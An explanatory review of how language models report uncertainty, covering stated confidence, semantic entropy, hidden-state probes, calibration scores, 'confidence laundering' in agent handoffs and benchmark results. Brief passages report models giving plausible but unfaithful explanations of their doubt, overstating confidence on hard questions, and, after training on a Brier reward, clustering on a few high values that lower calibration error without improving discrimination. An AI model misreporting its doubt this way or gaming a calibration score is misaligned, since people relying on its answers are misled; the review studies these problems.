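# Stated confidence and written explanations of doubt in language models: what they convey and what they lose

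## How a model can report doubt, and how the reports are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers have devised ways to attach a measure of doubt to an answer. The model itself can give a percentage, hedge, or explain what it is unsure of. Other programs can estimate the doubt from the model's probabilities, repeated answers, or internal activity. All of these methods can be compared on the question "What country was the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* born ..."

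*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how uncertainty can be lost in a handoff, where one component reaches a result under uncertainty and gives it to another that will act on it. In the paper's example, a model searches the web to find which country a film's composer comes from. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer, who was born in Germany, and James Newton Howard, who was born in the United States, so "Germany" is a defensible answer that depends on choosing Zimmer. The model finds snippets naming both men, but its summary leaves out Howard and says that Zimmer wrote the soundtrack and comes from Germany. The summary then goes to the receiver, or downstream component, which may be a second model, an ordinary program or a person.

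An uncertainty carrier is anything passed along with an answer to convey the model's doubt to whoever receives the answer.

### Six carriers for one doubt

The simplest way for a model to report doubt is with a number. The user asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, and the model replies with something like "Germany, 70%". This is stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalised confidence. It requires only an extra line in the prompt and works with any model that returns text, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. But the model generates the "70" token by token, just as it generates "Germany", and does not calculate it from how often such answers turn out to be right.

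A model can also express doubt with a phrase, as in "probably Germany", but people disagree about what such phrases mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. Researchers who want to score phrases therefore assign each one a probability range beforehand. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, offers ten phrases, with "Likely" standing for 60–70% and "Almost certain" for 90–100%. Numbers don't have to be converted this way, which is probably one reason 61% of the methods that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed use them.

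An uncertainty explanation is the model's written account of what it is unsure of and why. A good one for this question would read: "The film had two composers. I took the question to mean Zimmer; Howard was born in the United States." A poor one might attribute the doubt to possibly incomplete search results, which sounds just as reasonable but misleads the reader. An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the model's behaviour, whether or not the answer is right, and fluent writing is not evidence that it does.

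Token probabilities come from a step earlier, before any text exists. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product

$$p(a \mid x) = p(a_1 \mid x)\cdot p(a_2 \mid x, a_1)\cdots p(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $a$ is the answer, made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$. Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Long answers multiply more factors and so come out less probable, and researchers often take the $n$-th root to compensate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the answer's probability is the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to elicit or interpret it.

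The probability a model assigns to its answer reflects doubt about wording as well as doubt about fact. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which mean the same thing. The probability of the final word can also miss doubt that arose earlier. In the *Dark Knight* question, once the model has written that Zimmer composed the soundtrack, "Germany" can follow with a probability close to 1, even though the text could earlier have continued with either composer's name.

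Repeated sampling asks the question many times, with the randomness in the model's choice of tokens left on, and lets the answers show the doubt. Suppose that of ten answers seven amount to Germany, two to the United States, and one names both composers and both countries. The share that agrees with the main answer, 0.7, already works as a confidence score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a finer measure, semantic entropy. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each one, read together with the question, implies the other (a smaller language model does the checking), and then computes the spread over groups:

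$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$ or, in a simpler version, the group's share of the samples. With natural logarithms the ten answers above give about 0.80; ten answers with one meaning would give 0. Grouping matters a good deal. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Counted as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94; counted as two meanings, 0.33.

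The grouping can be wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which the method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and so flagged a correct one. They also warn that the method does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. Similarly, if all ten samples for the film question answer Zimmer, semantic entropy is zero even though the question is still ambiguous.

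The last carrier requires access to the model's insides. As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as likely error, from those numbers. The linear version in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) is

$$p(z=1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

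where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $z=1$ means that the answer is right, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on many past answers, each marked right or wrong, sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. For "Germany" the probe might return 0.55, and the receiver is back to a single number, this time one that the model never wrote. Shi and colleagues propose handing over a representation derived from the hidden state instead, which keeps more of the doubt but only helps a receiver able to use it.

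### Likely error, weak spot and next move

Suppose the receiver is a program filling in a table of composers' birthplaces, and the model answers "Germany". The program could use an estimate of whether that answer is likely to be wrong. It could also use the answer's fragile point, meaning the step, assumption or piece of evidence which, if changed, would most likely change the answer. It then has to choose a recovery action, such as verifying, searching again, asking the user, retrying, rerouting the task to another component or abstaining.

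Research papers and product descriptions often use "uncertainty" for all of these questions, yet an answer to one need not help with the others. "70%", "probably", an entropy of 0.80 and a probe reading of 0.55 all indicate how likely an error is, but contain no information about the composers. A careful reader of the ten raw samples would notice two countries and might work out why, but the fragile point is explicit only in the explanation.

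The size of a doubt also doesn't determine the right response to it. A cautious program that receives "70%" may verify Zimmer's birthplace. The check will succeed and raise the program's confidence in the answer, even though the doubt was about which composer the user meant. Asking the user, or giving the answer for both composers, would resolve it.

A standard way to decide how to act on doubt is to sort it by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a question with several valid answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense match aleatoric uncertainty with abstention and epistemic uncertainty with retrieval or further training. That is too coarse for the *Dark Knight* case, where the input is ambiguous but abstaining would leave an answerable question unanswered. Shi and colleagues use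 a longer list of sources, in which ambiguous intent, poor search coverage, an ill-suited tool and conflicting evidence each need a different intervention.

The same separation appears in mathematics, where researchers can test it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each model from many points along its own solution and counted how often it then reached the right answer. They considered a solution beyond recovery from a given point if the success rate was 10% or less there and at every later point they tested.

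Most often the model had little chance of solving the problem from the start, which is called a capability gap, and further attempts by the same model would be largely wasted. In a near miss, the model could still have succeeded throughout, so another try could well work. In the remaining cases, the model could still reach the solution up to a particular step but not after it, so it makes sense to go back to before that step rather than continue. A report that the final answer is probably wrong is equally true in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

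### Calibration and discrimination

The usual scores assess doubt about whether an answer is right, and they reward calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, about 70% of answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each answer $i$, every score below needs only a confidence $\hat p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

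Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

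$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

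$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat p^{+} > \hat p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\hat p^{+} = \hat p^{-}),$$

where $\hat p^{+}$ is the confidence on the right answer and $\hat p^{-}$ that on the wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

Three imaginary models give the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong, but state different confidence values. Each stated value gets its own bin.

| Model | Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
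|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on the eight right, 50% on the two wrong | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1.00 |
| C | 90% on seven right and one wrong, 40% on one right and one wrong | 0.04 | 0.140 | 0.69 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because its only bin has confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, a gap of zero. But its confidence is useless for finding the two errors, since all 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (8 × 2) are ties. Model B is badly calibrated but ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold at 55% catches both errors. For Model C, the right answer has higher confidence in 7 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1. Counting each tie as half, that gives 11/16, or 0.69.

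The Brier score ranks A ahead of B because it combines calibration and resolution, which a standard breakdown named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy (0.16 here). Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between answers given at different confidence levels. Model A has no penalty and no credit. Model B gets the largest possible credit, 0.16, but its calibration penalty is larger, at 0.178.

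B's fault is also much easier to repair. Stretching its scale so that 60% becomes something near 100% and 50% something near 0 would fix the calibration without changing the ranking. Rescaling can't fix A, because its constant confidence would stay constant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment, since it doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. That is a fair complaint if the receiver has to weigh the probability of an error against its consequences, but discrimination matters more to a receiver deciding which of ten answers to check.

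Real systems do behave like Model A. On clear images, the stated confidence of a small image-and-text model in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fell into a single bin. Plotted for calibration it looked the same as a confidence signal taken from inside the model, although the two differed by more than 0.4 in AUROC on the very same answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case. Stated confidence, agreement among samples and an internal signal all had an ECE of about 0.04, with no detectable difference between them, while sample agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (Those pooled ECE figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.)

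When a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly, using it to filter out errors also removes many right answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a signal with an AUROC of 0.71, close to Model C's, could cut the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding 52% of the right answers.

The choice of score matters more now that developers train models on it. One recent method gives a model the reward $z - (c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the stated confidence, and the squared term is the Brier penalty. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had become more like Model A, shifting among a few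 commonly used high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

Research on stated confidence began in 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to add a number or a word such as "medium" to its arithmetic answers. The training label was the model's own success rate on that type of problem. After about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, its confidence stayed moderately calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. Stated confidence had a better Brier score than token probabilities on questions with several correct answers (0.22 against 0.37, where lower is better), but a worse one on multiplication and division. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that prompting could replace this training for chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The confidence they stated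 was usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE). The paper noted that ECE does not measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since random guessing on yes-or-no questions with a constant 50% confidence scores perfectly. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) then scored calibration and discrimination separately for five models. Their stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five. Better prompts could reduce calibration error considerably, but discrimination remained difficult.

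### Scoring the fragile point

All three formulas use only the stated confidence and whether the answer was marked right or wrong. If one report on the film question reads "60%, because the film had two composers" and another reads "60%, because Zimmer's birthplace may be misremembered", they get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, although the first would lead the receiver to the problem and the second away from it. The scores also depend on the answer key. If the key has "Germany", a model that gave that answer with 99% confidence and never mentioned Howard would get a better Brier score than either report.

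Testing whether a report identifies the weak spot requires an answer key that records where each answer went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues built one from their restarts, marking in each suitable solution the step at which recovery was lost. Their probe for wrong final answers reached an AUROC of 0.81. They then tested whether several other probes could locate the marked step to within two steps, and compared them with a rule that guesses a point fairly late in the solution from its length alone. No single probe beat the rule. One trained specifically to locate the step did not beat it in any of the ten runs on the smaller model.

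The search for the failing step did no better than a guess from length, even though the AUROC for detecting errors was a respectable 0.81. The detection score therefore gave no indication of how poorly the search would do. The step may still be readable from the hidden states. Averaging several probes did beat the guess from length under one training variant, and the answer key is noisy because it relies on 4 to 16 restarts at each point tested. All the solutions also came from one model family working on hard mathematics.

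## What a single number or a short explanation leaves out

Shi and colleagues offer a general reason why a receiver often learns so little about what went wrong. The components of an agent system (a program in which models search, call tools and pass results to one another) hand over finished outputs, usually without the doubt behind them. Their argument combines a short piece of mathematics with a claim about numbers and written explanations. The mathematics is sound, but it supports only part of the claim.

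### Two states of doubt, one search query

Before a model commits to an output, it usually has several candidates. Shi and colleagues represent this state as a probability distribution $\pi$ over the possible outputs. The next component can't run a distribution, though. A search engine needs one query, and a tool needs one set of arguments. So the interface, meaning the format in which one component passes results to the next, applies some rule $\Phi$ that turns the distribution into a single output:

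$$y^* = \Phi(\pi).$$

The rule might simply pick the most probable candidate. In the paper's example a model is choosing among three search queries, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, and could be in either of two states:

$$\pi_1 = (0.95,\ 0.03,\ 0.02), \qquad \pi_2 = (0.36,\ 0.34,\ 0.30).$$

Both states produce $q_1$, so the search engine receives the same string even though the model strongly favored that query in the first state and had three queries nearly tied in the second. The rule is many-to-one, so nobody can recover the state from $q_1$.

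The paper measures the loss by entropy, the same quantity that semantic entropy applies to groups of answers. A single committed output has zero entropy, so the loss equals the entropy of the original state. With natural logarithms, this is 0.23 for $\pi_1$ and 1.10 for $\pi_2$, the latter being almost the maximum for three candidates. Shi and colleagues present this only as a rough gauge and don't claim that it covers every kind of loss.

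They call the effect on the receiver "confidence laundering." When an uncertain decision arrives in a tidy format, the receiver trusts it more than the state behind it warranted. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks as if someone had checked it. The summary that credits the *Dark Knight* soundtrack to Zimmer alone is an example.

The term covers something different from ordinary overconfidence. In state $\pi_2$ the model gives its chosen query only 36%, which may be exactly right. The excess confidence appears later, in a component that never received the 36% and uses the output as a premise. That component's output becomes a premise for the next one, so a whole chain of reasoning can depend on one doubtful search query.

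### What a confidence number restores

Attaching a confidence number solves the problem in the search-query example. If one query is marked 95% and the other 36%, the receiver can tell the two states apart. So the many-to-one argument proves that a bare output loses information about the model's doubt, but it doesn't prove that a number is insufficient. In the paper's notation, a better handoff is a pair $(y^*, z)$, where $z$ can be a number, a text or a representation taken from the model's internal state. The formalism doesn't rank these options.

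The case against numbers therefore needs the further claim that they merge states a receiver should treat differently. Shi and colleagues argue that a score can show that an output is risky, but often can't show which part of the decision was fragile or which recovery action fits. They add that scores are hard to combine over many steps when the risk comes from tool choice at one step and conflicting evidence at another.

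If a model answers "Germany, 60%", the other 40% could belong to a single alternative or be split among forty alternatives at 1% each. A receiver could reasonably check one alternative, but checking forty would be foolish. Giving the receiver the whole distribution would show which case applies.

A distribution over outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal the cause of the doubt, however. Suppose a model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "United States" 0.4. It may be unable to tell which of the two composers the user means, or the user may plainly mean Zimmer but the evidence about his birthplace is thin. The distribution is the same in both cases, but in the first the model should ask the user a question, and in the second it should search again. The state $\pi$, as the paper defines it, also leaves out the cause.

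A method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, separates the two. It samples $K$ readings of what the user wants and, for each reading $k$, estimates a distribution $p_k$ over the agent's next action. The entropy of the average distribution $\bar p$ then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)\Big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

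The bracket measures how much the readings differ about what to do, which only the user can resolve. The last term measures the doubt that remains once a reading is fixed, which more evidence might resolve. In the film question with five sampled readings, if the composer is Zimmer in three and Howard in two, and the country is certain under each reading, the total is 0.67 and all of it falls in the bracket. If the composer is Zimmer in all five and the country is split 0.6 to 0.4 under each reading, the total is again 0.67, but the bracket is zero. Any single number computed from the total would be the same in both cases.

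A written explanation could state the cause in a sentence. Shi and colleagues object that explanations depend on phrasing and mention some doubts while omitting others. One of their own examples illustrates the problem, apparently by accident. A model is asked whether the founder of the company behind the iPhone was born before the founder of Microsoft. It answers yes, because Steve Jobs was born before Bill Gates. The paper lists Apple's several founders among the doubts hidden by this answer, but doesn't mention that Microsoft also had more than one founder.

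A receiver with that explanation would look up Apple's other founders, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne, find that both were born before Gates, and keep the answer. Comparing Jobs with Microsoft's other founder, Paul Allen, would reverse the answer, because Allen was born in 1953, two years before Jobs. The explanation would be true and sound relevant, but it would omit the choice that changes the answer.

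### When a number is enough

How much the receiver needs to know depends on what it can do. The simplest useful case is a choice between answering and abstaining, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) works out for exams and benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the examiner announces. At confidence $p$, an answer has an expected score of

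$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, so an answer at 60% is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the model should give it. With a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, the same answer is worth −3, and the model should abstain.

The reason for the missing 40% doesn't affect either decision, because the scores for answering and abstaining don't depend on it. The receiver therefore needs only a calibrated number. The paper sets aside errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as giving an answer about mobile phones when a user asks about phones but means landlines. Asking the user a question would help in those cases, but the scoring rule gives no credit for it.

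The figures in this example are invented. A program receives the answer "Germany" with a confidence of 0.6. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. The doubt has one of two causes, which are equally likely. If the question is ambiguous, all the doubt is about which composer the user means, and asking the user removes it but subtracts 0.2 from the score. If the evidence is thin, searching removes the doubt but subtracts 0.1. Each remedy subtracts the same amount when it is the wrong one, but leaves the confidence at 0.6.

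| What the program does | Question is ambiguous | Evidence is thin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Search again | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Search, then ask if doubt remains | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the program can only accept or abstain, it accepts and earns 0.2 under either cause, so information about the cause adds nothing. If it can also take one recovery action, its best choice from the number alone is to search, which earns 0.5 on average. Given the cause as well, it would ask in the ambiguous case and search in the other, for an average of (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Information about the cause is then worth 0.35, more than the 0.2 earned by accepting the unchecked answer.

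In general, for causes $c$, actions $a$ and payoffs $U(a,c)$, the value of knowing the cause is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_a U(a,c)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_c\big[U(a,c)\big].$$

This is zero whenever one action is best under every cause. It can't be negative for a receiver who chooses well, because they can always ignore the extra information.

The figure of 0.35 is quite sensitive to the set-up. In the last row of the table, a program that can search first, then ask a question if doubt remains, scores 0.8 without information about the cause of the doubt, so that information adds only 0.05. But the program has to detect the remaining doubt. In the ambiguous case, a program that stops after confirming Zimmer's birthplace scores only 0.1.

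The value of knowing the cause of a doubt also depends on how common each cause is. If a share $s$ of the doubts are ambiguous questions, always searching earns $0.9 - 0.8s$ and knowing the cause earns $0.9 - 0.1s$. Knowing the cause therefore gains $0.7s$, as long as searching remains the best single action (up to a share of about 0.56). When nearly all doubts have the same cause, a number and a fixed response will do almost as well as a full diagnosis. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 moments in which an agent lacked information on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. The agent could look up the missing information in 89.1% of them, and had to get it from the user in the other 10.9%. With that mix, the gain in the illustration shrinks from 0.35 to 0.08.

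However, the mix of doubts was a poor guide to what helped the agents. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, agents that could only check facts completed 22.85% of tasks, and agents that could only ask the user completed 25.15%, even though the tasks required asking less often than checking. This is probably because failing to ask about a single preference can ruin an entire booking. Agents that could do both completed 28.17% when they chose by the entropy formula and 25.75% when they chose by a plain prompt, which suggests that choosing well mattered more than having both options. The differences are small for a test of 165 tasks, and on the airline tasks checking alone did slightly better than the formula.

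A wrong diagnosis can also be worse than none. Suppose the report in the illustration names the right cause with probability $r$, whatever the cause. A program that follows the report earns $0.05 + 0.8r$, so it beats the plain search only if the report is right more than 56% of the time.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested six models on choosing among three remedies: retrieving missing documents, asking the user about an ambiguous query, or reasoning step by step when the problem was the model's own limited ability. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o in 49%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 56%, because there were three causes to choose from. The mistakes leaned heavily towards ambiguity. Llama-3-70B put nearly everything down to it, so it recognised 97% of the ambiguous queries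 but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. In the illustration, a program that always follows such a report always asks the user and earns 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would earn by ignoring the report. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at identifying the cause of their uncertainty.

Some direct evidence suggests that reporting the cause of doubt separately changes what agents do. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that low confidence on a request like "find me a shirt" may mean that the shop has many similar shirts or that the user forgot to give a size, and a single score can't distinguish the two. The agents in the study therefore reported a second score for how incomplete the request was. On household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, their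 F1 for asking for clarification (a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions) was 36% higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence score with a written explanation.

Part of that gain may come from the instruction that went with the second score, which told agents to ask whenever that score reached 0.5. The extra reporting may also have slightly lowered task success, which averaged 27.0% across the study's five benchmarks with the second score and 27.8% without it. Matsnev found that agents that failed only under the new method had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

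### What the receiver can work out for itself

So far the receiver has depended on what the sender passes on, but it can also estimate the doubt afresh. Shi and colleagues argue that this is no substitute. If the receiver applies some estimator $g$ to the output, then

$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2)).$$

Two states that produced the same query must get the same estimate, however good the estimator is. This assumes that the receiver sees only the output.

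Real receivers often have more information. One that also gets the film question and the original search results can find Howard's name in them, even if the summary omits it. A receiver could even recover the full probability distribution, apart from small numerical differences, by running the same model on the same input, because a model's weights and input text together determine the probabilities it assigns. In that sense, the interface loses the doubt because it also drops the input. Keeping the input requires longer text and repeated computation, which is why systems pass on summaries.

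A model can also predict surprisingly well whether a different model will be correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. When they saw only the question, Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. When they also saw Llama3-70B's answer, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions were the more accurate, probably because Qwen2.5-72B knew more of the material.

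Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the past successes and failures of eight models. Its AUROC on the exam questions was 0.265 higher than Llama3-70B's own confidence achieved. It generalized less well to other kinds of question, where it needed some new examples to become calibrated.

For predicting a model's behaviour, a record of its past behaviour seems to be more useful than being that model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read their own measured history predicted their behaviour on tests with an average correlation of 0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history. Neither correlation is high, and the models predicted general tendencies, not whether a particular answer was right.

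In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined questions on which models differ and found a limit to what outsiders can learn about a model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. Across all questions, the other model's states mostly worked as well. But models tend to get the same questions right and wrong (they agreed on about 80% of the factual ones), so a probe can do well by detecting which questions are hard for every model.

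A model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onward. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that it reflects what a particular model can recall. A receiver may therefore lose little by checking a proof from scratch, but when it checks a remembered fact, it may be missing something that only the sender had. The three models in the main comparison had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

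All of these studies concern how likely an answer or a behaviour is, and none tests whether a receiver can reconstruct the cause of another model's doubt. The receiver clearly can't do this if the cause is something it was never told about, such as a failed search that the sender left out of its summary.

### What a text could carry

A stronger claim than that of Shi and colleagues is that putting things into words destroys information for good. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, make it about business and medical data, and their mathematics applies to doubt as well. Suppose that a receiver wants to know something that has $m$ possible values, and that after it reads a description $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about it remain. If the receiver has only the description, its chance of getting the value wrong is at least

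$$\frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}.$$

Suppose a confidence number leaves four causes equally likely. Then $\eta$ is 2 bits, $m$ is 4, and the receiver will name the wrong cause at least 63% of the time (a random guess would be wrong 75% of the time). A bigger receiving model doesn't lower this bound, because the formula depends only on the description and the question the receiver has to answer.

But the loss depends on the question, as Vandeventer and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, "loss development was adverse" loses nothing for a reader who only wants to know whether an insurer's losses developed badly, but nearly everything for one who wants the figures. A text can also include figures. For example, a model could pass on its query with the note "36% this query, 34% and 30% for two others; I wasn't sure which part of the question to search first." This note preserves the whole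 distribution from the paper's second state and the cause of the doubt. For a receiver choosing between retrying and asking, $\eta$ may well be zero.

A written explanation therefore doesn't have to lose information, but in practice it can. A model may leave out alternatives to keep the message short, or it may state a plausible doubt that had no influence on its answer. The SelfReflect tests examine whether models accurately summarize the spread of their own answers. Some things are also hard to put into words. Vandeventer and colleagues cite experiments in which people, even experienced tasters, often did little better than chance at matching wines to other people's written descriptions.

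Shi and colleagues concede that the receiver often needs to re-estimate uncertainty, and that numbers and explanations remain useful when a risk is local, simple or easy to put into words. Their preferred hidden-state representation outperformed both in their own experiment, but people can't read it, so they recommend adding a readable summary when someone has to inspect the result. They reserve the representation for doubts that are hard to recover from the output alone and that numbers or text would lose. Their *Dark Knight* example doesn't seem to need it, since a sentence naming both composers would have been enough.

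## How accurate stated confidence is

A receiver that can only accept an answer or abstain needs nothing beyond a calibrated confidence number. The best recent models come fairly close to providing one on short test questions. Weaker models don't, and stated confidence tends to be too high on hard questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can train on them. The questions come in four equal groups: physical puzzles (where does a marble end up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over?), multi-step arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model went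 through all the questions three times, giving a whole number from 0 to 100 as the probability that its answer was right. The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, even though the least accurate of them answered 55% of the questions correctly. They scored worse because a wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total, while one given with 25% confidence adds only 0.06.

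The random guesser is an odd standard, though, because it is rarely right. A fairer comparison is with a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy $A$, which gives a Brier score of $A(1-A)$. A score below this means that varying the confidence from answer to answer worked better than stating $A$ every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
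| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Twelve of the 15 models scored better than they would have by stating their average accuracy every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched that baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse. The two leading models have the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's comes more from getting answers right and Claude Opus 4.6's more from its stated confidence. The volunteer's confidence improved their score more than any model's did, although this was one person, with internet access and a minute per question.

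The mix of questions probably makes the models' stated confidence look more accurate than it is. The arithmetic was easy for nearly all the models, and the kiosk question clearly calls for a guess, so a model can state fairly accurate confidence by recognising which kind of question it is answering.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

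The nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether someone else's answer was a fabrication. On science trivia and school reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. (The logic result rests on only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the study kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form.)

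Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones can have a single cause, which is that confidence varies less than accuracy. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence will be overconfident by 20 points on a test where it gets 60% right, and underconfident by 15 points on a test where it gets 95% right.

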